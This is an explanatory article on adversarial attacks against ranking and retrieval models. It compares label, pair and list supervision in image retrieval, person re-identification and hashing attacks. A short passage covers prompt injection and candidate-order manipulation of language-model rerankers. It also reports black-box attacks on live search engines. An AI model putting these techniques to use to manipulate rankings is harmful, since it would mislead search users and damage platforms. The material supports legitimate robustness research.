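# Adversarial attacks on learning-to-rank models and how supervision granularity affects them

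## How ranking models learn and where an attacker can interfere

Learning to rank means training a model to order items for a query or a user. Search engines use it to order web pages, shops use it to order products, and image search and film recommendation use it too. People mostly look at the first few results, so a place near the top is worth money, and publishers and sellers have long tried to get there by means other than relevance. The old method is to stuff a page with keywords, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call term spamming in their survey *Robust Neural Information Retrieval*. An adversarial attack is more exact because the attacker chooses a small change to a page, an image, a query or a user profile by working out how the ranking model will respond to it.

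To choose well, an attacker needs a signal that separates helpful changes from useless ones. The signal can be a label on one item ("this page is relevant"), a preference between two items, or a whole ranked list. Researchers call these levels of granularity pointwise, pairwise and listwise supervision. Developers face the same choice when they train the model. Few researchers have directly tested whether the choice makes attacks stronger or helps them carry over to other models, so much of the answer has to come from comparing separate studies.

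### Scoring and sorting

A ranking model is usually a function $f(q,d)$ that takes a query $q$ and an item $d$ and returns one number. The system computes that number for every candidate and sorts the candidates by it. In a recommender, the user's history replaces the query. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2008), in *Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank*, write the procedure as $\mathrm{sort}(g(x_1),\dots,g(x_n))$, where $g$ scores one item at a time, and cite efficiency as the reason for this design. Searching through all possible orders would be impractical, since even 25 items have about $10^{25}$ of them.

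Large systems rank documents in two stages. A fast first-stage search cuts millions of documents down to a few hundred or a few thousand, and a slower, more accurate model, the reranker, orders the rest. An item has to get through the first stage before any attack on the reranker matters.

### Three losses and one example

Training adjusts the parameters of $f$ to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit human ratings or users' clicks. For example, a rater might grade three pages for one query, giving A a 2, B a 1 and C a 0, where 0 means irrelevant. If a half-trained model scores them 1, 2 and 0, it returns them in the order B, A, C, and its one mistake is placing B above A.

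A pointwise loss compares each score $s_i$ with its own label $y_i$ and ignores the other pages. The simplest is squared error:

$$L_{\text{point}}=\sum_i (s_i-y_i)^2$$

Here the loss is 1 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, for a total of 2. (Where labels are categories, the usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label.) The weakness of a pointwise loss is that it can heavily penalize a perfect ranking. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would put the three pages in the right order but give a loss of 300. In *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval*, Xu, Mo and colleagues (2025) likewise object that pointwise losses measure absolute scores when a ranking depends on relative order.

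A pairwise loss depends only on differences between scores. Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, introduced the best-known one, RankNet, at Microsoft. For a pair in which page $i$ belongs above page $j$, it is

$$L_{\text{pair}}=\log\left(1+e^{-\sigma(s_i-s_j)}\right)$$

with $\sigma$ a fixed scale constant, here 1. The misordered pair A–B costs 1.31. The correctly ordered pairs A–C and B–C cost 0.31 and 0.13, which brings the total to 1.75. Adding ten to every score changes nothing. A common alternative is the hinge loss, $\max(0,\,m-(s_i-s_j))$, which drops to exactly zero once the better item leads by the margin $m$. With a margin of 1, the pair A–B costs 2 and the other two pairs cost nothing.

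Pairwise data is also easier to supply. Burges (2010) points out in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART* that RankNet needs only a set of preferences, not grades. The preferences may even contradict one another, as when a judge ranks page 1 above page 2, page 2 above page 3 and page 3 above page 1. This also helps an attacker, who can extract pairs from any results page. Ten ordered results give 45 pairs.

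Cao, Qin and colleagues (2007), in *Learning to Rank*, objected that pairwise training ignores the fact that the thing to predict is a list. The model that came out of this work, ListNet, turns both labels and scores into probabilities of standing first, and then measures the mismatch. In the form that Bruch, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Analysis of the Softmax Cross Entropy Loss for Learning-to-Rank*, give,

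$$L_{\text{list}}=-\sum_i P_y(i)\log P_f(i),\qquad P_y(i)=\frac{y_i}{\sum_j y_j},\qquad P_f(i)=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The grades 2, 1, 0 become the probabilities 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The scores 1, 2, 0 become 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. The loss is 1.07.

Xia and colleagues proposed ListMLE, a likelihood loss that needs only an order, such as the order of a search engine's results, whereas ListNet needs grades. ListMLE treats the model's scores as odds in a draw without replacement. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of drawing the given order. For the order A, B, C, the probability under the example model is 0.245 for drawing A first and 0.881 for then drawing B ahead of C, so the loss is 1.53.

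The totals 2, 1.75 and 1.07 are in different units, so they can't be compared. The push each loss exerts on each score (its negative gradient) is more informative, because training follows those pushes.

| Page | Grade | Score | Push from squared error | Push from RankNet | Push from ListNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | +2.00 | +1.00 | +0.42 |
| B | 1 | 2 | −2.00 | −0.61 | −0.33 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.39 | −0.09 |

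Squared error, RankNet and ListNet all raise A's score and lower B's. Squared error leaves C's score unchanged because it already equals C's label, while RankNet and ListNet lower it to move C further below the better pages.

### Measuring a ranking

The standard yardstick for the finished list is nDCG, normalised discounted cumulative gain. Each item contributes a gain that grows with its grade, discounted by how far down it stands:

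$$\mathrm{DCG}=\sum_i\frac{2^{y_i}-1}{\log_2(1+\mathrm{rank}_i)}$$

nDCG is the DCG divided by the DCG of the best possible order, and it runs from 0 to 1. In the example the order is B, A, C. B contributes 1/1 = 1, A contributes 3/1.585 = 1.893, and C contributes nothing, so the DCG is 2.893. The ideal order A, B, C would give 3 + 0.631 = 3.631, so the nDCG is 2.893/3.631 = 0.797. Researchers often count only the first $k$ places and write nDCG@$k$.

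A ranking can have fewer misordered pairs and still have a worse nDCG, so an attack can look mild by one measure and severe by the other. In an example from Burges, the top page moves down three places and a relevant page from far below moves up five, which cuts the number of misordered pairs from thirteen to eleven. If those are the only relevant pages and they start at positions 1 and 15, the same move lowers nDCG from 0.77 to 0.44.

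A developer also can't simply train on nDCG, because it changes only when the order of the items changes, and its gradient is zero everywhere else. Raising A's score from 1 to 1.9 leaves the order unchanged and nDCG at 0.797, while raising it past 2 increases nDCG to 1. The losses above are smooth substitutes for nDCG. For labels that are only relevant or irrelevant, Bruch and colleagues proved that the average nDCG is never lower than $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the average ListNet loss, so lowering the loss raises a lower bound on nDCG. This guarantee fails for graded labels. The distinction between pairwise and listwise methods is not sharp. LambdaRank weights each pair's gradient by the change in nDCG from swapping the two items, and Xu and colleagues list it as pairwise but list LambdaMART, its decision-tree version, as listwise.

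An attacker who can observe only positions faces the same flatness, because an edit can close nine tenths of the score gap between a page and its rival without changing the page's position.

### What an attacker can touch and what an attacker knows

Attacks differ in what they alter. A perturbation attack changes an input to the trained model, such as the pixels of an image, the words of a document, the query, or a user's profile. A poisoning attack corrupts the training data, for instance with fake users or clicks, and takes effect once the developer trains the model on that data. The attacker usually aims to move a chosen item up the ranking (promotion) or down it (demotion).

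Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models*, write a promotion attack on a document $d$ as a search for a perturbation $\mathcal{P}$ such that

$$\mathrm{Rank}(q,\,d\oplus\mathcal{P})<\mathrm{Rank}(q,\,d),\qquad \|\mathcal{P}\|\le\epsilon,\qquad \mathrm{Sim}(d\oplus\mathcal{P},\,d)\ge\lambda$$

In words, the edited document must rank higher for the query than the original, the edit may change at most $\epsilon$ terms (the budget), and the result must stay similar enough to the original that a reader would not notice the edit. For images, the budget usually limits how much any pixel value may change. The budget matters when interpreting results because, without a limit, a seller could replace the page with a better one, which would not count as an attack.

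Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the target model, the ranking model under attack. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can use its gradients to compute which change raises a score fastest. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. These outputs sometimes include scores, but a public search engine shows only the order of results, a setting researchers call decision-based.

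To attack a closed model, an attacker usually trains a copy of it, called a surrogate, on the target's answers. The attacker uses the surrogate's gradients to compute a perturbation, then submits the perturbed input to the target. Success depends on transfer, the effect of a perturbation on a model other than the one it was made for. The surrogate need not be very good. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks against Dense Retrieval Models* (2023) covers first-stage search models that compare queries and documents as vectors. On a collection of web documents, the target had a mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the position of the first relevant result, times 100) of 41.71, and the surrogate reached 38.60. The attack scored 1.2 to 2.1 points lower with this surrogate than with the target itself in its place. *Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models*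 (2023) reports a similarly small gap for ranking models, again with a surrogate a few points weaker than its target. Both experiments use web-search benchmarks, so they are not evidence about images or recommenders.

Most papers summarize their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. Depending on the paper, that goal may be any improvement in rank, entry into the top ten, first place, or a rank above a particular rival, so a rate of 80% means something different in each case.

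### Three places where granularity enters

"A pairwise attack on a ranking model" can mean three unrelated things: the developer trained the target model on pairs, the attacker used a pairwise signal, or the target compares items two at a time when it runs.

Models trained on pairs or lists of pages often still score each page separately. RankNet learns from pairs but scores single pages because, as Burges and colleagues note, evaluating pairs would be too slow for many applications. A query with 1,000 candidates needs 1,000 scores, whereas comparing every pair would take 499,500 evaluations. In *Learning Groupwise Multivariate Scoring Functions Using Deep Neural Networks*, Ai, Wang and colleagues (2018) separate the loss from the scoring function. They call a scoring function univariate if each item's score depends only on that item, and observe that nearly all learning-to-rank algorithms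 produce one, whatever the loss. In a multivariate function, an item's score also depends on the rest of the list. Their motivating example is a search for a musician's name. If most of the results are recent, the user probably wants news or tour dates; if most are old, the user more likely wants a biography or discography.

An attacker who edits one page can change only that page's score if the model is univariate, but if it is multivariate, the same edit may also lower competitors' scores.

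The attacker's own signal is a separate choice again, and in the plainest case it hardly matters. Suppose the owner of page C wants first place, can edit only C, and faces a univariate model with known gradients. Write $x_C$ for the content of the page. Whatever loss $L$ the attacker picks, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_C}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_C}\cdot\frac{\partial s_C}{\partial x_C}$$

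The second factor is the same for every loss, and the first is a single number. With the scores of the example, a pointwise loss with a target grade of 2 pushes C's score up with strength 4, RankNet terms for ranking C above A and C above B push it up with strength 1.61, and a ListNet loss with all the target probability on C pushes it up with strength 0.91. All three point in the same direction in the space of possible edits, but they differ in how hard they push and when they stop.

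Supervision granularity can matter more when a single change affects many scores. Editing the query shifts every candidate's score, so the direction of the edit depends on how the loss weights A, B and C. The same is true of a single perturbation that an attacker adds to thousands of images. Granularity can also matter when the attacker has no gradients and must train a surrogate, because labels, pairs and lists carry different amounts of information about the target model. Most of the interesting experiments fall into one of these cases.

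Language models have made the run-time choice much more visible, since a developer can change it by rewriting the prompt, without retraining the model. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) distinguishes four schemes. In pointwise ranking, the model scores one document at a time. In pairwise ranking, it picks the better of two documents, and a sorting or aggregation step then has to assemble the list, as *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025) notes. In listwise ranking, it takes all candidates in one prompt and returns them in a new order. In setwise ranking, it repeatedly picks the most relevant document from a set.

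Run-time granularity, meaning how many candidates a model scores together, can give an attacker an additional way to interfere. In *Ranked by Position* (Zhang, Cheng and Chen, 2026), a language model reranked 25 films for a user in a single prompt. The attacker changed only the order of the candidates in the prompt, leaving film descriptions, labels and parameters alone, and kept the best of 50 random orders for each target film. The 300 targets were films in which the user had shown no recorded later interest. Averaged over all orders, most targets ranked outside the top five, but reordering alone moved 12.0% of the 300 from outside the top five to inside it. When the model scored each film separately, this figure was necessarily zero because there was no order to manipulate. Such pointwise scoring still put 15.7% of the targets in the top five through ordinary errors about content, which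 the attacker could not influence.

A further comparison by Zhang and colleagues indicates that the vulnerability comes from ordinary language models' dependence on the order of a list, not from comparing items jointly. They built a version that still compares all 25 films in one pass, with the same loss and training data as the vulnerable model, but arranged its attention and position codes so that input order has no effect. Its figure was also zero. Both remedies lowered ranking quality, with nDCG@10 falling from 0.829 for the vulnerable model to 0.784 for the order-independent one and 0.763 for pointwise scoring.

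Attack success rates are also hard to compare across run-time schemes. *The Ranking Blind Spot* (2025) runs the same two attacks against pairwise, setwise and listwise prompts, but it counts success as a reversed preference for pairs, selection from the set for sets, and first place for lists. By chance, an item would win a pair half the time but come first in a list of ten only one time in ten, so a higher success rate for pairs could reflect an easier goal.

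Three options in each of three places make 27 combinations, but most studies vary only one place and let the chosen model and dataset determine the other two. A result that favours listwise attacks against one image retrieval system is therefore weak evidence about listwise attacks against a language model that compares documents in pairs.

In papers on "multi-granular" attacks, "granularity" usually refers to the unit of text that the attacker edits, not to whether supervision uses labels, pairs or lists. RL-MARA, the method of Liu, de Rijke and colleagues, mixes replacements of words, phrases and sentences within one document, while their "single-granular" baselines are attacks that use only one of those units. RL-MARA evaluates edits of every size with the same pointwise signal, the relevance score that a surrogate model gives to the edited document, together with a rating of how natural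 the text still reads.

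## One image perturbation made from labels, pairs and ranked lists

Researchers have compared the three signals most directly in image search. An image retrieval network turns each image into a vector of features and returns the database images whose features are closest to the query's. Perturbing the query changes its distance to every database image at once, so the choice of loss can change the direction of the attack.

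These studies mostly use universal perturbations, each a single faint pattern of pixel changes that an attacker computes once and then adds to any image. In the survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020) explain that such a pattern can exist for image classifiers because the boundaries between a network's categories run in related directions around different images, so the same change can move most images across a boundary.

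In *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval* (2018), Li, Ji and colleagues applied universal perturbations to image search to make it return irrelevant images. They computed the perturbation three times, from labels, from pairs and from ranked lists. The paper appeared at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2019, and it still seems to be the only one that uses all three signals in the same attack procedure. *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (2020) also computes universal perturbations, but to raise or lower the rank of chosen images.

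### One procedure, three losses

The attack is white-box. Li and colleagues start from an empty pattern and go through 1,691 training photographs repeatedly. For each photograph, they resize it and the pattern together to a random size, compute how the loss changes with each pixel of the pattern, and move every pixel value one step in the direction that lowers the loss. They limit each pixel change to within $\pm\epsilon$ and keep the retrieval network fixed.

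The attacker also needs to know which images count as similar. All three versions determine this from clusters rather than human judgements. The k-means algorithm groups 6,403 images by the target model's features, and two images in the same group count as relevant to each other.

For the label version, Li and colleagues train a small classifier on top of the retrieval network to predict an image's cluster. The cluster serves as a pseudo-label. If $Z_i$ is the classifier's output for cluster $i$ and $t$ is the cluster of the clean image $x$, the loss for a pattern $\delta$ is

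$$L_{\text{label}}=\max\Big(0,\;Z_t(x+\delta)-\max_{i\neq t}Z_i(x+\delta)\Big)$$

It falls to zero once any other cluster has a higher output than the right one.

The pair version drops the classifier and works on feature distances. Take a query with perturbed features $f'$, an image $k$ from the query's own cluster, and an image $j$ from the farthest cluster. The loss is

$$L_{\text{pair}}=\sum\max\big(0,\;\alpha+d(f_j,f')-d(f_k,f')\big)$$

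where $d$ is distance and $\alpha$ is a margin. This is the triplet loss, a standard loss for training retrieval networks, with the two distances swapped. Training pulls similar images together and pushes dissimilar ones apart. The attacker does the reverse, and the loss reaches zero only when the dissimilar image is closer to the query than the similar one by the full margin.

### Deriving the list loss

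For the list version, Li and colleagues rank the clusters by distance from the clean query and give the farthest cluster the highest rating. At each step they draw one image from every cluster, which gives a short list that spans the whole database. The attacker then tries to raise the nDCG computed with these ratings, which would be perfect only if the search returned its results in reverse order.

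Since nDCG has no useful gradient, the attack weights pairs as LambdaRank does. The paper's gradient formula has slips, such as subtracting a term from itself, but the intended version is easy to work out.

Write $d_j$ for the distance between the perturbed query and image $j$, and $y_j$ for the image's upside-down rating. For any two images with $y_j>y_k$, the attacker wants $d_j<d_k$. A smaller distance means a higher place, so the score of an image is $-d_j$, and the RankNet loss for the pair becomes

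$$C_{jk}=\log\left(1+e^{\,d_j-d_k}\right)$$

Differentiating with respect to the pattern gives

$$\frac{\partial C_{jk}}{\partial\delta}=\rho_{jk}\left(\frac{\partial d_j}{\partial\delta}-\frac{\partial d_k}{\partial\delta}\right),\qquad \rho_{jk}=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,d_k-d_j}}$$

The factor $\rho_{jk}$ is close to 1 when the pair is far from the order the attacker wants, one half when the distances are equal, and close to 0 when the pair is safely in that order. So far this is a pairwise attack on every pair in the list. The listwise part is one more factor, the nDCG change from swapping the two images at their current ranks $r_j$ and $r_k$:

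$$g=\sum_{y_j>y_k}\left|\Delta_{jk}\right|\,\rho_{jk}\left(\frac{\partial d_j}{\partial\delta}-\frac{\partial d_k}{\partial\delta}\right)$$

$$\left|\Delta_{jk}\right|=\frac{1}{\mathrm{DCG}_{\text{best}}}\left(2^{y_j}-2^{y_k}\right)\left|\frac{1}{\log_2(1+r_j)}-\frac{1}{\log_2(1+r_k)}\right|$$

Stepping against $g$ brings the highly rated, dissimilar images closer and pushes the similar ones away.

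Four images with ratings 3, 2, 1 and 0 show what the extra factor does. The best possible DCG is 7 + 1.893 + 0.5 = 9.393. The table gives the nDCG change for each swap, first with the images in the attacker's order (3, 2, 1, 0 from the top) and then in the honest order, where the attack begins (0, 1, 2, 3).

| Ranks swapped | Change from the attacker's order | Change from the honest order |
|---|---|---|
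| 1 and 4 | 0.424 | 0.424 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.319 | 0.160 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.157 | 0.039 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.064 | 0.128 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.007 | 0.030 |

The list loss puts most of its weight on the top of the results. The three pairs that involve first place carry 90% of the weight in the attacker's order and 77% in the honest order, compared with 50% if all six pairs counted equally. In the honest order, the pair containing the current top result and the most dissimilar image carries more than half of the total weight.

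### Drops on six networks

Li and colleagues attacked six networks, which combined each of three standard image networks (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-101) with two ways of condensing its output into one feature vector (MAC and GeM). They tested the attacks on two collections of landmark photographs, Oxford5k and Paris6k, and on revised editions of both with easy, medium and hard settings. They measured mean average precision (mAP), which is high when relevant images fill the top of the list, and the share of relevant images among the first ten.

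On the original Oxford5k, ResNet-101 with GeM had an mAP of 86.2 before the attack. The label pattern cut it to 68.5, the pair pattern to 34.8 and the list pattern to 31.7. Each network has 14 such results, and the mean dropping rate is the average percentage lost over all 14.

| Network | Labels | Pairs | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, MAC | 15.5% | 44.4% | 48.3% |
| AlexNet, GeM | 43.5% | 54.1% | 56.9% |
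| VGG-16, MAC | 61.8% | 66.9% | 68.0% |
| VGG-16, GeM | 57.6% | 62.6% | 63.7% |
| ResNet-101, MAC | 31.3% | 59.7% | 62.6% |
| ResNet-101, GeM | 23.8% | 66.7% | 68.5% |
| Average | 38.9% | 59.1% | 61.3% |

The perturbation made from ranked lists performs best on every network, which Li and colleagues attribute to the extra ranking information. But about nine tenths of the average improvement over labels comes from moving to pairs. Moving from pairs to lists adds only about 2 points, and never more than 4.

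Across all six networks, the list pattern did more damage than the pair pattern in 71 of 84 results, with one tie. The exceptions include VGG-16 with MAC on Paris6k, where the pair pattern did more damage in all seven results. On the original Paris6k collection, it reduced that network's mAP to 23.8, compared with 25.4 for the list pattern. On Oxford5k, the list pattern did more damage to the same network in all seven results. The label pattern occasionally did more damage than both. On the hard setting of Oxford5k, VGG-16 with GeM had an mAP of 14.2 under the label pattern and 15.4 under each of the others.

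### Why the gap may not be about granularity

The label version differs from the pair version in at least three ways besides the type of supervision, so we can't conclude from the table that pairs are a much better signal than labels.

The label loss targets a classifier that the search engine doesn't use. Retrieval depends on distances between features, and a pattern can change the classifier's answer without moving the features very far. The label loss also falls to zero once the image enters a neighbouring cluster, though many of the original results may still be close by. The triplet loss stays above zero until the similar image is farther away than a very dissimilar one. Any wrong cluster is enough for the label loss, while the pair and list losses move the image toward the farthest one. The retrieved images fit this explanation. For photographs of buildings, Li and colleagues found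 that the label pattern retrieved dogs, while the pair and list patterns both retrieved sculptures and oil paintings and also looked more like each other.

Perturbations made from labels come within about 5 points of those made from pairs on VGG-16, but fall 43 points short on ResNet-101 with GeM. If the problem were simply that labels carry little information, we would expect them to do badly on every network. It seems more likely that a classifier works as a stand-in for some networks and not for others, though nobody has tested this.

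The smaller gap between pairs and lists is also hard to interpret. The pair version uses only the nearest and farthest clusters, while the list version uses every cluster and weights the pairs by position. Li and colleagues do not report a version with all the pairs and equal weights, so either change could account for the 2 points. The lists are artificial too, since they come from cluster distances rather than human judgements of relevance.

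The paper also reports no error bars. Oxford5k and Paris6k have only 55 queries each, and the 14 results per network overlap heavily because the revised collections reuse the same photographs. The list pattern computed on ResNet-101 with MAC lowered that network's performance by 62.6%, while the one computed on ResNet-101 with GeM lowered it by 67.9%. The pattern made for the MAC network was 5 points less effective than one made for a different network, so it can't have been close to the best available. A difference of 2 points between losses could therefore easily come from how well each optimization happened to go.

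Randomly resizing the training images matters far more than the choice of supervision signal. With the list loss, the drop on AlexNet with GeM was 24.7% at a fixed training size of 1,024 pixels and 56.9% with random sizes between 256 and 1,024 pixels. The label version with random sizes reached 43.5%, so the "worst" signal (labels) with random resizing did better than the best signal (lists) with a fixed size.

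Losses on feature distances beat this particular label loss by a wide margin on four of the six networks and by a small margin on the other two. Ranked lists may be slightly better than pairs.

### Transfer, a copied model and Google Images

Li and colleagues also tried each pattern made from ranked lists on the other five networks. These patterns transferred well between the MAC and GeM versions of the same network, with drops of 35% to 68%, and poorly between different networks, with drops of 8% to 24%. They didn't run this test on patterns made from labels or pairs, so the results don't show which kind transfers best.

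For an attacker without access to the target's parameters, they built a surrogate by a method they call rank distillation. The attacker submits queries to the target, records the ranked lists, and trains a copy to reproduce the order. Full lists are too long to fit directly, so training has two stages. In the first, the attacker cuts each list into bins and draws one image per bin, which teaches the copy the rough order of the whole database. In the second, the attacker trains only on the top results, with a smaller learning rate and margin. Both stages use a hinge loss on pairs. For an image $n$ that the target ranks above image $m$, it is (with the two distances in their proper order, which the paper reverses)

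$$\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;d(q,r_n)-d(q,r_m)+\beta\big)$$

where $q$ is the query, $\beta$ is the margin and $\lambda$ gives top results more weight. So the target supplies lists, the copy learns from pairs taken out of them, and the attacker then goes back to the losses above to compute a pattern on the copy.

| Where the attacker computed the pattern | Drop on AlexNet, GeM | Drop on VGG-16, GeM |
|---|---|---|
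| Same architecture, random parameters | 5.5% | 1.7% |
| Same architecture, public pretrained version | 33.0% | 28.9% |
| Copy made by rank distillation | 39.7% | 44.7% |
| The target itself | 56.9% | 63.7% |

A perturbation made on the copy does about 70% of the white-box damage. Much of that is possible without a copy, because the targets are fine-tuned versions of public networks and a perturbation made on the public version already works fairly well. Distilling the copy adds 7 points in one case and 16 in the other. The method assumes that the attacker knows the target's architecture, which is a strong assumption for a commercial search engine.

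Li and colleagues also tested the pattern on a commercial system, Google Images. They submitted 100 photographs from the Oxford and Paris collections with and without the pattern, and found that 62.85% of the original results were absent from the new ones. The keyword that Google attached to one photograph changed from "monochrome" to "tree". They had no relevance judgements for Google's results, so they couldn't compute a loss of accuracy, and some of the absent images may have been replaced by others just as relevant. They also don't report how many results change after a harmless edit of the same size, such as heavier compression. The test does show that a pattern computed elsewhere can disturb a live system, but it doesn't compare patterns made from labels, pairs and ranked lists.

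A different group went further with the same idea of learning from returned lists. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *QAIR*, attacked one image at a time and let the attacker keep querying the target. They needed a number that shows whether a trial perturbation is helping when all the attacker sees is a list of images. The obvious choice is to count how many of the original top results are still there, but the count stays flat until an image drops out. Their alternative gives the image at rank $i$ of the original top $K$ a weight modelled on the gain in nDCG:

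$$\omega_i=\frac{2^{K-i}-1}{\sum_{m=1}^{K}\left(2^{K-m}-1\right)}$$

For five results, the weights are 0.58, 0.27, 0.12, 0.04 and 0. An image that moves from rank $i$ to rank $j$ contributes $\omega_i\omega_j$ to the loss. If the first result slips to second place, its contribution falls from 0.33 to 0.16, while a plain count would not change. The weighted loss therefore gives the attacker some guidance even when no further image has dropped out of the results. In plots of the two losses around a target network, the weighted loss reaches zero with a smaller perturbation. Both losses use the same list, so this comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of position weights than the 2018 one does.

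The attackers in *QAIR* also start with no images of their own. They submit one image, pick ten spread evenly through the 1,000 results, submit those, and repeat. After 1,111 queries they have enough ranked lists to train a surrogate on triplets, and they use its gradients to choose which perturbations to try on the target. *QAIR* reports a 98% success rate against Bing Visual Search, using an average of 33 queries per image. The attack's formal goal is to remove all of the original top results. The 98% is a share of attacks, while the 62.85% for Google is a share of results, so comparing them doesn't show which engine was easier to fool.

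### Labels and lists in person re-identification

*Beyond Universal Person Re-ID Attack* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2019) is the closest study to a repetition of the 2018 one, and involved some of the same researchers. It concerns person re-identification, in which a system gets a picture of a pedestrian and ranks pictures from other cameras by how likely they are to show the same person. The researchers made universal patterns for this task on five networks, with a label loss and a list loss.

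Their label loss pushes the image towards the identity to which the network assigns the lowest probability, so it has a distant target, unlike the label loss of the 2018 study. Their list loss lowers average precision, which mAP averages over queries. Sorting has no gradient, so they instead assign each database image to a bin by its distance from the query. An image near the edge of a bin counts partly towards the next one, so the bin counts and the precision computed from them change smoothly as the perturbation changes.

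They also report what happens when the attacker uses a pattern on a different network, which the earlier transfer test left out. The table shows the percentage of mAP lost, averaged over the Market-1501 and DukeMTMC-reID datasets.

| Signal | Same network | Different network |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 86.9% | 33.2% |
| List | 98.9% | 45.3% |
| List plus a smoothness penalty | 96.0% | 83.2% |

Perturbations made from ranked lists worked better in all ten cases when tested on the network they were made on, and in 32 of 40 cases when tested on a different one. The size of the advantage varied widely. On DukeMTMC-reID, a perturbation made on DenseNet121 and tested on ResNet50 removed 62.9% of mAP when made from labels and 89.9% when made from lists. But perturbations made on ShuffleNet, a small network, transferred slightly worse to all four other networks when made from lists. When both the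 dataset and the network changed, lists gave better results in 41 of 50 cases.

This is better evidence on transfer than anything in the 2018 paper, but it compares a loss on classifier outputs with a loss on feature distances, and the tables have no pair version in between. Ding and colleagues also adapted several rival attacks to universal patterns and noted that similarity-based attacks generally did more white-box damage than classification-based ones. One of these rivals pushes each image's features away from where they started, without using pairs or lists. That fits the suspicion that attacking the distances the search uses matters most.

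The smoothness penalty, added in the last row of the table, has a larger effect than the choice of signal. It adds 38 points of transfer, about three times what the list loss adds over labels. The penalty discourages abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which keeps the pattern from relying on the quirks of one network. The paper reports results for the penalty only with the list loss, so a pattern made from labels with the same penalty might transfer nearly as well.

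Another experiment on the same task does include pairs. In *Transferable, Controllable, and Inconspicuous Adversarial Attacks on Person Re-identification With Deep Mis-Ranking*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained a network to produce a separate perturbation for each image, and varied only the attack loss. The target, AlignedReID, normally puts a correct match first for 91.8% of queries. The attack reduced this to 28.5% with a standard label loss, 13.7% with a modified label loss, 4.5% with a reversed triplet loss, and 1.4% with the modified label loss and the reversed triplet loss together.

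Pairs again beat labels, although only for one target and one dataset. The two label losses differ by 15 points, while the better one trails the triplet loss by 9, so the choice of label loss can matter more than the switch from labels to pairs. Wang and colleagues attribute the standard version's poor result to a conflict with another part of their objective, which keeps the perturbed image looking natural. Combining label and triplet losses worked better than using either alone, which suggests that labels contain some useful information that pairs lack.

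Newer architectures also seem vulnerable. *Look Closer to Your Enemy* (2022) applied this combined attack to TransReID, which is built on a vision transformer, and the share of queries with a correct first match fell from 95.1% to 5.2%. An improved attack with the same combined loss lowered it to 0.9%.

### Hashing and the number of reference images

Hashing systems make large image collections quick to search by giving each image a short code, such as 32 values of $+1$ or $-1$. They rank images by Hamming distance, the number of positions in which an image's code differs from the query's. Attacks on hashing allow a cleaner test because they can all work on the same codes and differ only in the images that guide them.

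Wang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable and Efficient Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Deep Hashing-Based Retrieval*, compared three such attacks. HAG pushes the query's code away from its original code. SDHA pushes it away from the codes of relevant images. Their own attack, PgA, pushes it away from the codes of relevant images and towards those of irrelevant ones. In one set of runs, they gave every attack the same optimizer and 20 steps. The table shows the mAP remaining for 32-value codes, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

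| Guidance | FLICKR-25K | NUS-WIDE | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 81.4 | 76.7 | 57.9 |
| The image itself (HAG) | 25.0 | 15.4 | 15.2 |
| Relevant images (SDHA) | 24.7 | 18.3 | 15.4 |
| Relevant and irrelevant images (PgA) | 16.2 | 12.4 | 12.5 |

An attack that uses only the image itself causes most of the drop in performance. Adding relevant images doesn't help, but adding irrelevant ones as well lowers the score by another 3 to 9 points. PgA also concentrates on the code positions it still has to flip, but in separate runs this accounted for only about 1 point or less.

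The equal optimizer matters here. When each attack ran with its original settings, SDHA beat HAG on FLICKR-25K by 4.7 points, and with the same optimizer the lead shrank to 0.2. The 2-point advantage of lists over pairs in the 2018 study is smaller than this. (There is an exception. On a network that its developers had hardened with adversarial examples, SDHA kept a lead of nearly 9 points on FLICKR-25K, though not on the other two datasets.)

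PgA also shows how a signal about many images can shrink to a signal about one. For codes $a$ and $b$ of length $K$, the Hamming distance is $\tfrac12(K-a\cdot b)$. A sum of distances to many relevant codes $b_i$, minus a sum of distances to many irrelevant codes $b_j$, is therefore linear in the attacked code, and the attacker can add up all the reference images beforehand:

$$b^{\star}=\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_{i,j}\left(w_i b_i-w_j b_j\right)\Big)$$

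A weighted vote determines each position of $b^{\star}$, with relevant images counting for their own value at that position and irrelevant images counting against theirs. The attacker then moves the query's code as far from $b^{\star}$ as possible. The formula compares one image with one target, as in a pointwise attack, but the target contains information from the whole collection. At least for hashing, then, the number of items in the loss is a poor guide to how much information the attacker is using.

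The same vote helps an attacker who wants the search to return a particular kind of image. Attacks of this type usually targeted one randomly chosen image of that kind. *Targeted Attack for Deep Hashing based Retrieval* (2020) instead targeted a code that represents a set of them. In the 2023 equal-optimizer runs on FLICKR-25K, mAP was 41.7 with the single target and 34.2 with the set. The set also gave a lower mAP on the other two datasets, but by smaller margins. These figures measure damage to the original results, not how often the wanted images appeared.

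### Image and text retrievers since 2025

AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-101 are old networks. Many current systems use models such as CLIP, which places images and text in one feature space so that users can search for images with text or for captions with an image. There are many attacks on these models, but no study appears to have repeated the three-way comparison of labels, pairs and lists on them.

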